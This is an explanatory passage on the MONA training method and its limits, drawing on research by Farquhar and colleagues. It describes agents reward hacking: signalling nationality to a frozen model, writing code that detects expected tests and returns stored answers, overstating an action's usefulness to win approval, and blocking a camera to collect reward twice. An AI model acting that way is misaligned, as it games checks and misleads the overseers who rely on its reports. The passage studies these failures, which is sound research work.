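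Whether approval prevented reward hacking depended on its source. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a rerun, in which a frozen model completed the task from the summary and its result became the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, and the reward hacking came back. Reruns may give more accurate credits than an overseer, but the agent also learns from them which preparations raise its later reward, including preparations for cheating.

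MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. An agent also has a reason to make an action sound more useful than it is, because approval depends on what the overseer believes.

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less measured reward than one trained normally, and it can't easily learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but which proved brilliant. In a small grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, letting the agent learn from more future steps improved its performance when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, but also made it more likely to block the camera. In 2025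 the researchers thought the AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

In the refactoring example, the developer has to choose whether later rewards reach earlier segments. If they do, an estimator that overvalues tidy code does no lasting harm, but the agent may learn to write easy tests early on. If they don't, the agent has no reason to write easy tests unless the overseer approves of them, but an overseer who overvalues tidy code will teach the agent to refactor every time.
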